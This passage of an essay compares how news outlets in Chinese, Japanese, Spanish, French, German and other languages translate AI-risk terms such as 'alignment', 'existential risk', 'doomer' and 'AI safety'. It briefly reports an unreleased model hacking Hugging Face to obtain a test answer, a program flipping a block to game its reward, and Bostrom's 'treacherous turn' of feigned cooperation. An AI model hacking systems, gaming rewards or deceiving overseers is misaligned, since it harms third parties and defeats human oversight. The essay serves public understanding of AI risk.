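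Chinese readers therefore got a better explanation than readers of most of the European reports. The gloss is still narrow because it defines goal alignment as carrying out instructions, and an instruction is only one way of expressing a goal. *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, the same text as republished on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer to a test question. The model had followed a rule against tricking people but did not treat hacking a company as wrong. A reader relying on the gloss might fairly argue that the model was aligned, because it was told to find the answer and found it.

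The longer form, "value alignment", makes it clear that morality is involved, but its Chinese translation can be ambiguous. 价值 can mean what something is worth as well as what people hold dear, so some writers prefer 价值观对齐, which uses the unambiguous word for a person's values. The English term is no clearer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats it as another name for "AI alignment" or "agent alignment". A Chinese reader who sees both the short and the long form could reasonably expect them to mean different things, though an English writer may have used them interchangeably.

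### Japanese: アラインメント

Japanese writers usually spell the English word in katakana, the script for foreign words, as *arainmento*, which has none of the associations of 对齐. It may remind Japanese drivers of wheel alignment, although garages tend to drop the first "n" and write アライメント (*araimento*). Some people writing about AI also use the shorter spelling, so a search for one spelling misses articles that use the other.

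*The ABCs of AI Alignment*, a beginner's guide published in April 2025 on a Japanese site for programmers, assumes that readers will find the term puzzling. A rabbit character asks the questions and says the term sounds difficult. The guide explains alignment as making an AI's goals and behaviour consistent with human intentions and values, but the rabbit still wonders why an ordinary AI wouldn't simply listen to what people say. In Japanese, "listening to what someone says" is the everyday way to describe a child's obedience. The guide answers that a capable AI fills in whatever people left unsaid, and gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores traffic rules because someone asked it to hurry.

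The rabbit is invented, so it shows what the author expected readers to think, but not how many real readers make this mistake. When a word suggests nothing by itself, readers depend entirely on the gloss, and without one they will probably take the word to mean obedience.

Some loanwords are easier to understand. *Japanese translation of AI safety terms*, a list drawn from the Japanese edition of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives コントロール問題 (*kontorōru mondai*) for "the control problem", and everybody in Japan knows *kontorōru*. "Alignment" isn't on the list. The most elegant entry is for "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that has only been pretending to cooperate turns on people. The translator used 面従腹背 (*menjū fukuhai*), an old four-character idiom for obeying someone to their face while defying them inwardly. Educated readers understand it at once, but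 as the compiler points out, anyone who searches for it will find pages unrelated to AI. *Arainmento* is hard to understand but comparatively easy to look up.

A native alternative is 価値整合性 (*kachi seigōsei*, value consistency), which appears in the example sentence for "alignment problem" in DiQt, a dictionary that users can edit. People know *seigōsei* as a word for accounts that add up or stories without contradictions. But Bostrom's Japanese translator had already used it for "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition", a term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Readers also would not connect *arainmento* or *seigōsei* with *zure*, the Japanese government's word for "misalignment" in the Seoul ministers' statement.

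### Spanish: *alineación* and *alineamiento*

Spanish has two nouns formed from *alinear* (to align), *alineación* and *alineamiento*. Dictionaries give both the basic meaning of lining things up, but their uses differ. *Alineación* is the word for a football line-up. *Alineamiento* is more common in foreign policy, where a government's *alineamiento* with Washington is its loyalty to the United States, and biologists use it for comparing DNA sequences. Some Spanish-speaking AI researchers prefer *alineamiento*, perhaps because it sounds more technical.

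Journalists who covered the subject in September 2026 seem to have preferred *alineación* instead. BBC News Mundo and El Economista both used it, as did Handley (2026), in *El problema de la alineación vuelve al centro del debate*, for the Spanish edition of the technology site Gizmodo. Three outlets are far too few to show which form is more common, and no study appears to have counted their use. Readers who know both forms may also think they differ in meaning, though they don't. The political sense of *alineamiento* could suggest that an "aligned" AI has taken a country's side, which the football sense of *alineación* doesn't.

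A typo that swaps two letters turns *alineación* into *alienación* (alienation). Spell-checkers won't flag the error, and *alienación* also appears in articles about technology.

How articles explain the term matters more than which ending they give the noun. Handley describes the problem as making sure that AI acts within the goals and limits that humans set. El Economista defines alignment as a system's adherence to the human intentions behind its development and use, even in situations its training did not cover. It then devotes a section to the difference between an order and an intention, using a Google DeepMind experiment as its example. Researchers wanted a program to place a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. The program turned the red block upside down, which raised the underside without putting the block on top of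 the blue one.

But the explainer changes its subject partway through. It quotes Alexandro López González, who coordinates the AI degree at Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana and told a panel there that the technical challenge is to control the probability of wrong decisions based on "dirty" data. That is a problem of task reliability, which better data might fix. In the block experiment, by contrast, the program achieved the goal it was given. English speakers now use "alignment" for both problems, so the newspaper made no mistake, but a reader may conclude that an AI escaping human control is an extreme case of bad data.

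### Intentions, obedience and values

When reporters explain "alignment", they tend to drift from "does what people intend" towards either "obeys" or "shares our values", which are both easier to picture. AFP explained it as obedience in September, and BBC News Mundo explained it as sharing human values.

If "alignment" is translated as "obedience", the program that flipped the block counts as aligned, because it did exactly what it was rewarded for. Readers will look out for rebellious machines and may miss the danger of an obedient one that takes an order too literally. They may also conclude that companies only need to make AI more submissive, which would not stop a criminal from giving the orders.

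"Shares our values" has a different drawback, which is that readers may well ask whose values. Koenfucius illustrates the problem with a Gallup poll on the values America most needs, in which 46% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats chose patriotism, while 10% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose equality. The phrase also suggests that the machine has values in the way a person does, which scientists can't confirm. And it shifts attention to political bias in chatbots, which is important but has little to do with extinction.

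"Intention" is the safest of the three for a newspaper, though it isn't precise either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that it can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the user expected or an outcome the user would have approved of. After an accident, people can easily decide they had intended something else. Jha and colleagues want researchers to tell non-specialists openly that the word has several meanings. A reporter could do the same by adding half a sentence on whether the expert is talking about errors, social harm or a takeover.

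All of this is inference from the wording. Apparently nobody has given newspaper readers the rival translations and asked what they understood.

### The GIST dataset

The largest published collection of translated AI terms is GIST, which has about 5,000 terms in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, built it from 879 papers that won prizes at 18 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2023. A language model picked out the technical terms, and the researchers dropped any that occurred in only one paper. Another model then filtered the list, and three AI experts checked it. The collection also includes terms from existing glossaries, including an Arabic one from the government of the United Arab Emirates and a French one from the organisation DataFranca.

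The team first tried machine translation, but three systems produced identical translations for only 43% of the terms in Chinese and 10% in Arabic. So it hired people through Amazon's crowdwork platform, asking for bilingual AI specialists and testing them on ten terms. Ten people translated each term into each language. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, chose the best of those ten translations and an eleventh from Google Translate.

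Other crowdworkers then compared samples of the results. When GPT-4o's choice differed from the translation most people had given, they preferred GPT-4o's more often in all five languages. They also preferred GIST to an earlier and much smaller glossary. In the French comparison, which covered only 77 terms, they judged GIST's version better in 44% of ratings and the older one better in 14%, and mostly found both good in the rest.

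GIST is useful for translating research papers, and its results are also relevant to newsrooms that keep lists of approved terms. Swapping the listed term into a finished translation tended to make Arabic, French and Russian translations worse, because the surrounding words no longer agreed with it in gender or number. Asking a language model to revise the whole sentence around the term worked better.

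It is weak evidence about newspapers because its sources are papers and glossaries by specialists, and a translation that raters consider correct may be one that no editor would print. Liu and colleagues estimated how often AI terms are translated rather than borrowed from English, with 95% for Chinese, 72% for French and 54% for Japanese. That fits the contrast between 对齐 and *arainmento*. But the figures come from asking a language model which practice was more common in academic and technical writing, not from counting actual uses.

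GIST also allows only one translation per English term, as its makers acknowledge. "Alignment" needs at least two, even within computer science. In machine translation research, it has long meant matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation, and Liu and colleagues use it that way in their own paper.

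## Translating "existential risk" and "doomer"

"Existential risk" looks easier to translate than "alignment" because French has *existentiel*, German *existenziell*, and Spanish and Portuguese *existencial*. *Risque existentiel* and *existenzielles Risiko* are both correct, but readers already use these adjectives for other things. "Doomer" is difficult because few languages have a common word for a person who expects doom, so each news desk has to choose a word, often in a hurry and for a headline.

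### What "existential" brings to mind

French readers first associate the adjective *existentiel* with philosophy. A *crise existentielle* is what people go through when they wonder what their life is for, a subject many readers will remember from school that Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about. English has the same association, but it is stronger in languages that took the adjective from philosophers. Russian *ekzistentsial'nyi* has little use outside philosophy and psychology, and the everyday Russian noun for existence, *sushchestvovanie*, looks nothing like it. Japanese philosophers use 実存 (*jitsuzon*) for what the existentialists meant by existence, so the literal translation 実存的リスク sounds like a term from existentialist philosophy. Japanese writers can avoid this with 存亡 (*sonbō*), an older word for survival or ruin.

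German readers may associate the term *existenzielles Risiko* ("existential risk") with money. *Existenz* means existence, but also livelihood. *Existenzangst* is often the fear of not being able to pay the bills, and an *Existenzgründer* is a person who starts a business. German insurers use *existenzielle Risiken* for misfortunes that could ruin a household, such as a disabling illness or a huge claim for damages. A headline calling AI an *existenzielles Risiko* could therefore seem to be about jobs.

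Newspaper readers also know the adjective from reports about war. Israeli leaders have long called Iran's nuclear programme an existential threat, which French reporters write as *menace existentielle*, Spanish ones as *amenaza existencial* and Arabic ones as *tahdīd wujūdī*. This meaning is the closest to Bostrom's because it concerns survival, though of a state. It may explain why some journalists pair the adjective with "threat" when they write about AI. InfoMoney printed *ameaças existenciais* on 14 September 2026 and BBC News Brasil *ameaça existencial* the next day, while BBC News Mundo stayed closer to the researchers' term with *riesgos existenciales*. "Threat" suggests a nearer danger than "risk" does, and Bostrom's definition includes dangers with a very small probability, which few people would call threats.

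| Language | Calque | What the adjective can also suggest | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *risque existentiel* | doubts about the meaning of life | *risque d'extinction*, *fin de l'humanité* |
| German | *existenzielles Risiko* | losing one's livelihood | *Auslöschung der Menschheit* |
| Italian | *rischio esistenziale* | *danno esistenziale*, lawyers' term for harm to someone's quality of life | *estinzione dell'umanità* |
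| Spanish | *riesgo existencial* | doubts about the meaning of life | *extinción humana* |
| Portuguese | *risco existencial* | doubts about the meaning of life | *fim da humanidade* |
| Russian | экзистенциальный риск | existentialist philosophy | угроза существованию человечества (threat to humanity's existence) |
| Arabic | خطر وجودي | existentialism; a danger to a state | فناء البشرية (the perishing of humanity) |
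| Japanese | 実存的リスク | existentialist philosophy | 人類滅亡 (the downfall of the human race) |

The table lists wordings a journalist could use. Nobody seems to have counted how often newspapers choose the plainer wording over the calque.

English-speaking writers sometimes leave out "risk" and attach "existential" to other nouns. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, a column for China Daily, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2025) wrote of "existential warnings" from Sam Altman and of "existential worries" that some people dismiss as too far off. In context, an English reader understands that both are about humanity's survival. In French, *inquiétudes existentielles* suggests anguish about the meaning of one's own life, as in Sartre's fiction. To keep Walsh's meaning, a translator has to make it explicit, with something like "worries about the survival of humanity".

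### Chinese: 生存风险

Chinese writers can avoid philosophical associations by using 生存风险 (*shēngcún fēngxiǎn*, survival risk). 生存 is an ordinary word for staying alive, but it can also mean getting by financially. A young office worker facing a rent increase feels 生存压力 (survival pressure), and business reporters can write about the 生存 of a struggling company. As in German, readers may therefore think the danger is economic unless the writer specifies whose survival is at stake, as in 人类生存风险 (risk to humanity's survival).

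The main alternative, 存在风险 (*cúnzài fēngxiǎn*, existence risk), is closer to the English but causes more confusion. 存在 can mean "existence" or "to exist", and 存在风险 is the usual way to write that something carries a risk, as Chinese banks do in the small print of investment products. The sentence 人工智能存在风险 therefore reads as "artificial intelligence carries risks", which hardly anyone would dispute. Searching a newspaper archive for 存在风险 would turn up many articles about savings and very few about human extinction.

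Some writers insert the suffix 性, which turns the noun into an adjective, to get 存在性风险. This removes the ambiguity but sounds like a textbook. 存在主义风险 is a mistake, because 存在主义 means existentialism. It is an easy mistake to make, since dictionaries give the philosophical meaning of "existential" alongside the general one.

A journalist who wants none of these can write 灭绝风险 (*mièjué fēngxiǎn*, extinction risk). Readers know 灭绝 from stories about dinosaurs and river dolphins, so they need no explanation. But the term doesn't cover a future in which people survive under permanent misrule.

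### Jensen Huang and the end of humanity

The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction, avoided the word "existential" even in its introduction, which used the phrase "advanced AI's most severe risks". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly rejected such warnings. Journalists in several countries then had to name what he was rejecting, and their headlines are useful for comparison because they cover nearly the same remarks.

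In the United States, CBS News ran the headline *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). On 21 September, the Bangkok business daily bangkokbiznews (2026) put the warning in quotation marks in its Thai headline. The quoted part means "AI may kill humans in 10 years", and in the rest Huang tells people not to create fear beyond the evidence. The same day, the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl ran the headline *AI zniszczy ludzkość do 2030 r.?* (2026), which asks whether AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

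None of these headlines contains a word for "existential", and readers can understand them all without having heard of the academic field, but some are clearer than others. On its own, the quoted Thai warning could mean that AI will kill only some people, because Thai nouns have no plural form and the warning has no word for "all". The bangkokbiznews summary makes the meaning clear with จุดจบของมนุษยชาติ, "the end of humanity". In the Polish headline, Nvidia's boss "has no doubts", but readers have to open the article to learn that he disagrees.

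The deadlines differ as well. Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, while 2030 was less than four years away. Plain wording seems to invite a deadline, because "AI will destroy humanity" is a prediction and readers ask when, whereas "AI poses an existential risk" describes a situation and needs no date. Four headlines are too few to show that journalists generally prefer plain words, and an editor may be tempted to make a danger sound as lurid as possible when the story is about a man dismissing it.

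On 16 September, 顏 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese site NOWnews that Huang was rebutting Anthropic, under a headline that begins "AI doomsday theory is all hype!" (*AI末日論都是炒作！黃仁勳駁Anthropic*). The word for "doomsday theory", 末日論 (*mòrì lùn*), ends with the same character as the Chinese words for the theory of evolution and for conspiracy theory, so it can sound respectable or cranky. It names a doctrine, and to name its followers, a writer has to add another character, 者. English-language headlines that month often named the followers instead.

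### "Doomers vs boosters" in thirteen languages

At six in the morning on 15 September, the South African broadcaster eNCA posted *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP report from New York that opened by describing "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". Just before one o'clock, Euronews published *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a guide by Una Hajdari that also promised a who's who. Its menu links to twelve translations, so readers can compare how one newsroom handled the word "doomer" in many languages on the same day.

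The table lists the words in the headlines and when each page went online, in Central European Summer Time. The Polish words come from the page's web address. The table leaves out the Russian and Persian versions because their addresses are in English and don't show how the headlines were worded.

| Language | For "doomers" | For "boosters" | Published | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | doomers | boosters | 12:49:35 | |
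| Italian | *doomers* | *boosters* | 12:50:51 | |
| Arabic | المتشائمون (pessimists) | الداعمين (supporters) | 12:51:07 | |
| Turkish | *felaketçiler* (catastrophists) | *hız yanlıları* (supporters of speed) | 12:51:13 | |
| Spanish | *'doomers'* | *'boosters'* | 12:51:24 | 14:42:09 |
| German | *Doomer* | *Booster* | 12:51:28 | |
| Portuguese | *céticos* (sceptics) | *entusiastas* (enthusiasts) | 12:51:50 | 13:01:43 |
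| French | *alarmistes* (alarmists) | *partisans* (supporters) | 12:52:06 | |
| Hungarian | *AI-pesszimisták* (AI pessimists) | *optimisták* (optimists) | 12:52:31 | 15:10:49 |
| Greek | απαισιόδοξοι (pessimists) | υπέρμαχοι (champions) | 12:52:40 | |
| Polish | *doomerzy* | *boosterzy* | | |

In English, "doomer" is a mocking word for a gloomy person who predicts catastrophe. A translator who replaces it with a word from another language usually has to leave out part of that meaning.

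Four versions kept the word "doomer". In German and Polish, it already follows local grammar. Euronews' *KI-Debatte* (2026) has *die Doomer*, without the English plural "s", which German nouns ending in "-er" don't take, and the Polish *doomerzy* has the ending for a group that includes men. Italians normally leave borrowed nouns unchanged in the plural (*i film*, *i computer*), so the "s" in Euronews' *Doomers contro boosters* (2026) shows that the word is still treated as foreign. In Spanish, Euronews' *'Doomers' contra 'boosters'* (2026) puts both labels in quotation marks, the usual Spanish way of marking a foreign word when italics aren't available.

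Keeping the word "doomer" avoids a mistranslation, but readers who look it up may find the cartoon of the young man in the black hat before anything about AI. This is especially likely in Russia, where *dumer* has been familiar for years from the cartoon and from playlists of melancholy "doomer music". To Germans, the other label, *Booster*, means above all a Covid vaccination, and the verb *boostern* means to get one. A headline about *Doomer* and *Booster* might seem to be about vaccines if it did not begin with the German words for "AI debate".

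### Sceptics, alarmists and pessimists

The Portuguese choice is the most misleading. Euronews' *Céticos vs entusiastas* (2026), whose headline continues with "who's who in the global dispute over the risks of AI", uses "sceptics" for people who worry about AI, such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and "enthusiasts" for people like Huang, who calls the warnings nonsense. But a sceptic in a dispute over risks is normally someone who doubts them, and Portuguese newspapers use *céticos* in this sense for people who doubt man-made climate change. A reader who applies the same logic to AI will take Huang for a sceptic and Amodei for an enthusiast.

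*Céticos* makes sense only if it means people who are sceptical about AI itself, and even then it fits Amodei badly. He runs one of the leading AI companies, and his fear depends on the technology becoming enormously powerful, as he expects it to. Zeta Luiss' *The growing fear of superhuman AI*, an English-language article from the Italian journalism school Luiss, uses the word more naturally. In its introduction, academics warn of extinction while "skeptics abandon generative tools". These are two separate groups, and people in the second can give up chatbots without having any view on extinction.

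A headline that divides the AI debate into two camps leaves out the real sceptics. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who is neither a doomer nor a booster, has argued for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI companies do now. She is one of six people pictured at the top of *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide by McQue (2026) for the American broadcaster NPR. McQue describes the debate as involving "a range of competing voices and ideologies" and expressly denies that it is a clash between two sides. If a Portuguese newspaper had used *céticos* for people like Gebru, the word would have been accurate.

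French readers got a clearer picture of who was who, but also an opinion. An *alarmiste* is someone who raises the alarm without good reason, so Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) implies in its headline that the warnings are exaggerated. One defence of the choice is that "doomer" is also an insult, which a neutral French word would have hidden. But someone who calls Hubinger a doomer is mocking his gloom and may still think his estimate is about right, while someone who calls him an alarmist is saying it is too high. Some people who worry about AI also call themselves doomers as a joke, whereas a scientist is unlikely to call himself an alarmist.

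French has a closer equivalent in *catastrophiste*, a person who predicts catastrophes. It can also be dismissive, but the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made it somewhat more respectable with his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (For an Enlightened Catastrophism), in which he argued that people will prevent a disaster only if they believe it is coming. Spanish and Portuguese have *catastrofista*. An Italian editor could have used *apocalittici* and *integrati*, Umberto Eco's 1964 labels for the opponents and supporters of mass culture. Educated Italians know both labels well, and using them would have made the dispute over AI sound like an old one.

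The French headline sets alarmists against supporters and then mentions the risks of AI. *Partisans* is vague here because the headline doesn't state what the supporters support. The Arabic version omits this too.

The Greek, Arabic and Hungarian headlines settled on "pessimists", which is polite and rather weak. Pessimism is a temperament, and a person can be pessimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as expensive shares or chatbots that keep making things up. The word also suits some of the people concerned less well than it seems to. Hubinger's estimate of above 10% is consistent with thinking that humanity will probably survive the decade, and he is alarmed by how much is at stake. "Doomer" has the same weakness in English, because it covers both people who expect catastrophe and people who merely refuse to rule it out.

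The Turkish headline, in Euronews' *Yapay zekâ kavgası* (2026), contains the best translation of the ten. *Felaketçi* combines *felaket* (catastrophe) with a suffix that can mark a person's trade or cause, much like the "-er" in "doomer". It keeps the prediction of catastrophe and sounds faintly ridiculous. A reader without context might briefly wonder whether the *felaketçiler* favour disaster, because a *darbeci*, from *darbe* (coup), is someone who carries out or favours coups. *Hız yanlıları* (supporters of speed) is clearer than the English "boosters" because it makes clear what this camp wants, and therefore that the argument is partly about how fast companies should go.

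### What the timestamps suggest

Nine translations have a known publication time. The first, in Italian, appeared 76 seconds after the English, and the last, in Greek, after 185 seconds. Nobody can translate an article in 76 seconds, but the timestamps record only when each page became public. A team of translators could have finished beforehand and waited for the English version to be published.

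Other evidence also makes machine translation more likely. Euronews gives every story a number, and the nine translations have numbers between 9914299 (French) and 9914310 (Hungarian). That block contains exactly twelve numbers, enough for these nine and, presumably, the Polish, Russian and Persian versions. The English article's number is almost 200 lower, so the publishing system seems to have created all the translations together, some time after the English page. All the timed versions list Hajdari as the author. The Greek summary spells Amodei's surname ΑμοΝτέι, with a capital letter in the middle, which is an odd mistake for a person to make or overlook.

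The Hungarian headline was probably changed after publication. The page's address contains *doomerek-es-boosterek* (doomers and boosters), with Hungarian plural endings. Websites usually generate an address from the first headline and keep it, because changing it would break links. The headline is now *AI-pesszimisták és optimisták* (AI pessimists and optimists) (Euronews, 2026), and the page last changed at 15:10, more than two hours after it went up. Somebody on the Hungarian desk seems to have decided that readers would not understand *doomerek*. The address and the summary also use *MI*, the Hungarian abbreviation for artificial intelligence, while the new headline uses the English "AI" and has a stray space before *optimisták*. The inconsistency and the stray space are more typical of a person typing in a hurry than of a program.

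The Spanish article's web address describes it as a guide to who is who in the worldwide battle over the risks of AI. By 14:42 the headline was about a battle that "divides the future" of AI, and the summary placed the dispute in Silicon Valley. The editor apparently kept *doomers* but rewrote the words around it. The Portuguese page changed after ten minutes and still used *céticos*. That change may have been to a photograph or a comma, so it does not prove that anyone reviewed and approved the word.

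The timing, the numbering and these mismatches suggest that a program produced the first versions. If so, five of the ten versions whose first headline words are visible or can be guessed began with the English loanword, and one desk then removed it. An automatic system would also help explain why a single newsroom could call the same people sceptics in Lisbon and alarmists in Paris, since its Portuguese and French translations need not match.

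### Why plain phrases travel better

In the short summary under the English version's headline, Amodei "warns AI could wipe out humanity" and Huang "calls it nonsense". The summary went through the same process as the headline, at the same time, and came out almost intact.

In French, AI could *anéantir* (annihilate) humanity. The German verb is *auslöschen* (extinguish), the Italian *spazzare via* (sweep away), the Portuguese *extinguir* (extinguish or make extinct) and the Hungarian *elpusztít* (destroy). Euronews used a verb for making something vanish in Greek and one for exterminating in Arabic. The verbs differ slightly in meaning, but readers of every version learn that Amodei fears the end of the human race. The Portuguese summary also partly corrects the misleading impression given by *céticos*, for readers who reach it.

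Only the Spanish version uses a milder phrase, that AI could *amenazar el futuro* (threaten the future) of humanity. The editor who rewrote the headline may have chosen it. The phrase happens to be closer than the other versions to the neglected half of Bostrom's definition, in which people survive but lose the future they could have had.

Nearly every translation also kept Huang's "nonsense", for example as *Unsinn* in German and *disparate* in Spanish. In French, he only brushes the fears aside. The Hungarian translation puts the word in quotation marks, which the English summary does not, so it reads as a direct quotation rather than a report of his opinion.

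"Wipe out humanity" is easier to translate than "doomer" because its meaning is clear from its words. Every language has words for the verb and the object, and a translator who picks a slightly different verb changes little besides the tone. To translate "doomer", someone has to know whom English speakers call by that name, what those people believe and what the speaker thinks of them, and then convey all of it in one word. A wrong guess about any of these can place people on the wrong side of the debate.

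Euronews's article of 9 September on Coxon's resignation, also available in thirteen languages, had a headline that was easier to translate for the same reason. It quoted "a gamble with our lives", which uses only ordinary words. AFP translated Coxon's version of the phrase as *jouent avec nos vies*, and EFE used the Spanish verb *juegan*. Both verbs mean "play" as well as "gamble", so the companies sound a little more careless in French and Spanish than in English, but it is still clear who is in danger and whom Coxon blames.

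Ordinary words are not always clear, since AFP had to explain Coxon's "crunchtime" and "endgame". Two articles from one broadcaster are weak evidence for a general rule, and no study seems to have tested whether readers of different languages understand ordinary phrases better than labels. The comparison within the 15 September article is stronger evidence, because its headline and summary had the same author, subject and deadline.

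Editors will probably keep using labels anyway, because headlines have little room. "People who think AI could wipe out humanity" is eight words, and "doomers" is one. But newsrooms can sometimes fit a description into two words, as with *hız yanlıları*.

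## Translating "AI safety" and "frontier AI"

"AI safety" and "frontier AI" are made of ordinary words, like the phrases Euronews translated best, but a translator can easily turn them into natural-sounding phrases that give readers the wrong idea. Many languages have one word for both "safety" and "security", and the nearest word for "frontier" often means a national border.

### Safety and security in English

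Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents, such as a handrail, and "security" for protection against people who mean harm, such as a lock. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, even if its goals or training data are uncertain, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can keep its records secret but harm patients because it is biased.

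Their main example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether noise has garbled anything. A checksum doesn't protect against an intelligent enemy, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Stopping such an enemy takes cryptography and a secret key. Safety and security specialists therefore need different tools, which is a practical reason for keeping the two words distinct.

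English speakers often don't separate safety from security. As Lin and colleagues point out, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The two also overlap in practice, since a hacker who takes over a car can make it crash. But Lin and colleagues place existential threats under safety, because the feared system would be malfunctioning or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Someone who takes "AI safety" to mean protection against hackers will miss the part of the field concerned with extinction.

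### Languages with one word

German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese each have a general word that covers both safety and security. In each language, that word appears in both the term for a seat belt and the name of an organisation that deals with enemies or attackers.

| Language | Word | In "seat belt" | In the name of an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheitsgurt* | the federal cybersecurity office, BSI |
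| Spanish | *seguridad* | *cinturón de seguridad* | the UN Security Council |
| Russian | безопасность (*bezopasnost'*) | ремень безопасности | the Federal Security Service, FSB |
| Chinese | 安全 (*ānquán*) | 安全带 | the Ministry of State Security |

German *Sicherheit* and Chinese 安全 can each mean "safety" or "security". The rest of the phrase usually makes the meaning clear, as in *Sicherheitsgurt* (seat belt), which is about accidents. The meaning is much less clear with "AI", since an AI system can have an accident, be attacked or help an attacker. A German reader who sees *KI-Sicherheit* in a headline has to guess which of these the article is about. In Chinese policy, too, AI 安全 covers both accidents and attacks.

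Specialists have found ways to distinguish safety from security in languages that use one word for both. German engineers often borrow the English words "Safety" and "Security". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which deals with both reactor accidents and stolen uranium, distinguishes *seguridad tecnológica* (technological safety) from *seguridad física* (physical security) in Spanish, and 核安全 from 核安保 in Chinese. A newspaper could do something similar for AI, but *seguridad tecnológica* would make most readers think of passwords. A short gloss, such as "preventing AI from causing accidents or escaping control", would be clearer.

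### French: *sûreté* and *sécurité*

French has two words for "safety" and "security", *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but their meanings depend on the industry. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and French law uses *sécurité* as the broader term, which also includes protection against sabotage. Almost the reverse is true in aviation, where *sécurité* means preventing crashes and *sûreté* means keeping weapons off aircraft. In computing, *sécurité* usually means protection against attackers. The word appears in the full name of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, whose *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025) also uses it to translate the name of Germany's BSI.

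Writers on AI can follow any of these traditions, and they don't all follow the same one.

| English term | French name | Where |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institutes (Britain, the United States, Singapore) | *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA* | Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* |
| International AI Safety Report | *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* | title of the International AI Safety Report's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) |
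| International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée* | page header of the same report |
| Safety and Security Model Reports | *Rapports de Sécurité et de Sûreté des Modèles* | a framework document from METR, an American group that tests AI models |

The French edition of the International AI Safety Report has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in its page header. Bengio's note mentions implications *en matière de sûreté et de sécurité*, which presumably follows the usual English order, "safety and security", so *sûreté* would mean "safety". The METR document has the same two words in the opposite order. If that translator also kept the English order, *sécurité* means "safety" there, and a reader who had learned the words from Bengio's note would swap their meanings.

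France's own institute opened on 31 January 2025 as the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, or INESIA. LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory and one of INESIA's four members, translates the name as the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security", although INESIA represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes. Campus France, the public agency for foreign students, uses a verb instead in its title *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), and "secure" is even harder to read as a reference to accidents than "security".

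"Security" is a reasonable reading, since LNE describes the institute as dedicated to national security as well as public trust, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is also a member. The French government may have liked a name that suited both ANSSI and foreign safety institutes. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025) presents INESIA as a way to *créer la confiance* (create trust). That phrase fits either meaning, as people may distrust AI because it makes mistakes or because criminals can break into it.

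The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, and in one sentence from Quebec the meaning is unclear even in context. Jean-François Lalonde, a computer vision researcher at Université Laval, was explaining why the public needs a French word for "jailbreaking", which means tricking an AI system into ignoring its ethical limits. He said the word would help *alimenter un débat public éclairé sur la sécurité entourant les systèmes génératifs*, or feed an informed public debate on the *sécurité* surrounding generative systems (Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026)). He could have meant security, because a jailbreak is a deliberate attack, or equally safety, because the limits it removes are there to stop the system from giving harmful answers. An English translator would have to choose one or write "safety and security",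 which would be accurate only if he meant both.

### A change of name in London

On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

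It was unclear how much had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the trade magazine Computing, reported that the institute would turn away from bias, free speech and the risks of AI and towards cybersecurity and crime. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) that dangers might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, that is a safety problem, so the institute had kept at least some of its safety work.

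English readers could argue about all this because the two names differ in English. German uses *Sicherheit* for both "safety" and "security", so both names translate as *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. In a literal translation of Computing's headline, the *Sicherheitsinstitut* would have dropped *Sicherheit*, and readers would reasonably conclude that it no longer worked on safety or security. Spanish, Russian and Chinese have the same difficulty. A reporter can keep the English names and explain them, or leave out the name and report what the institute will and won't do.

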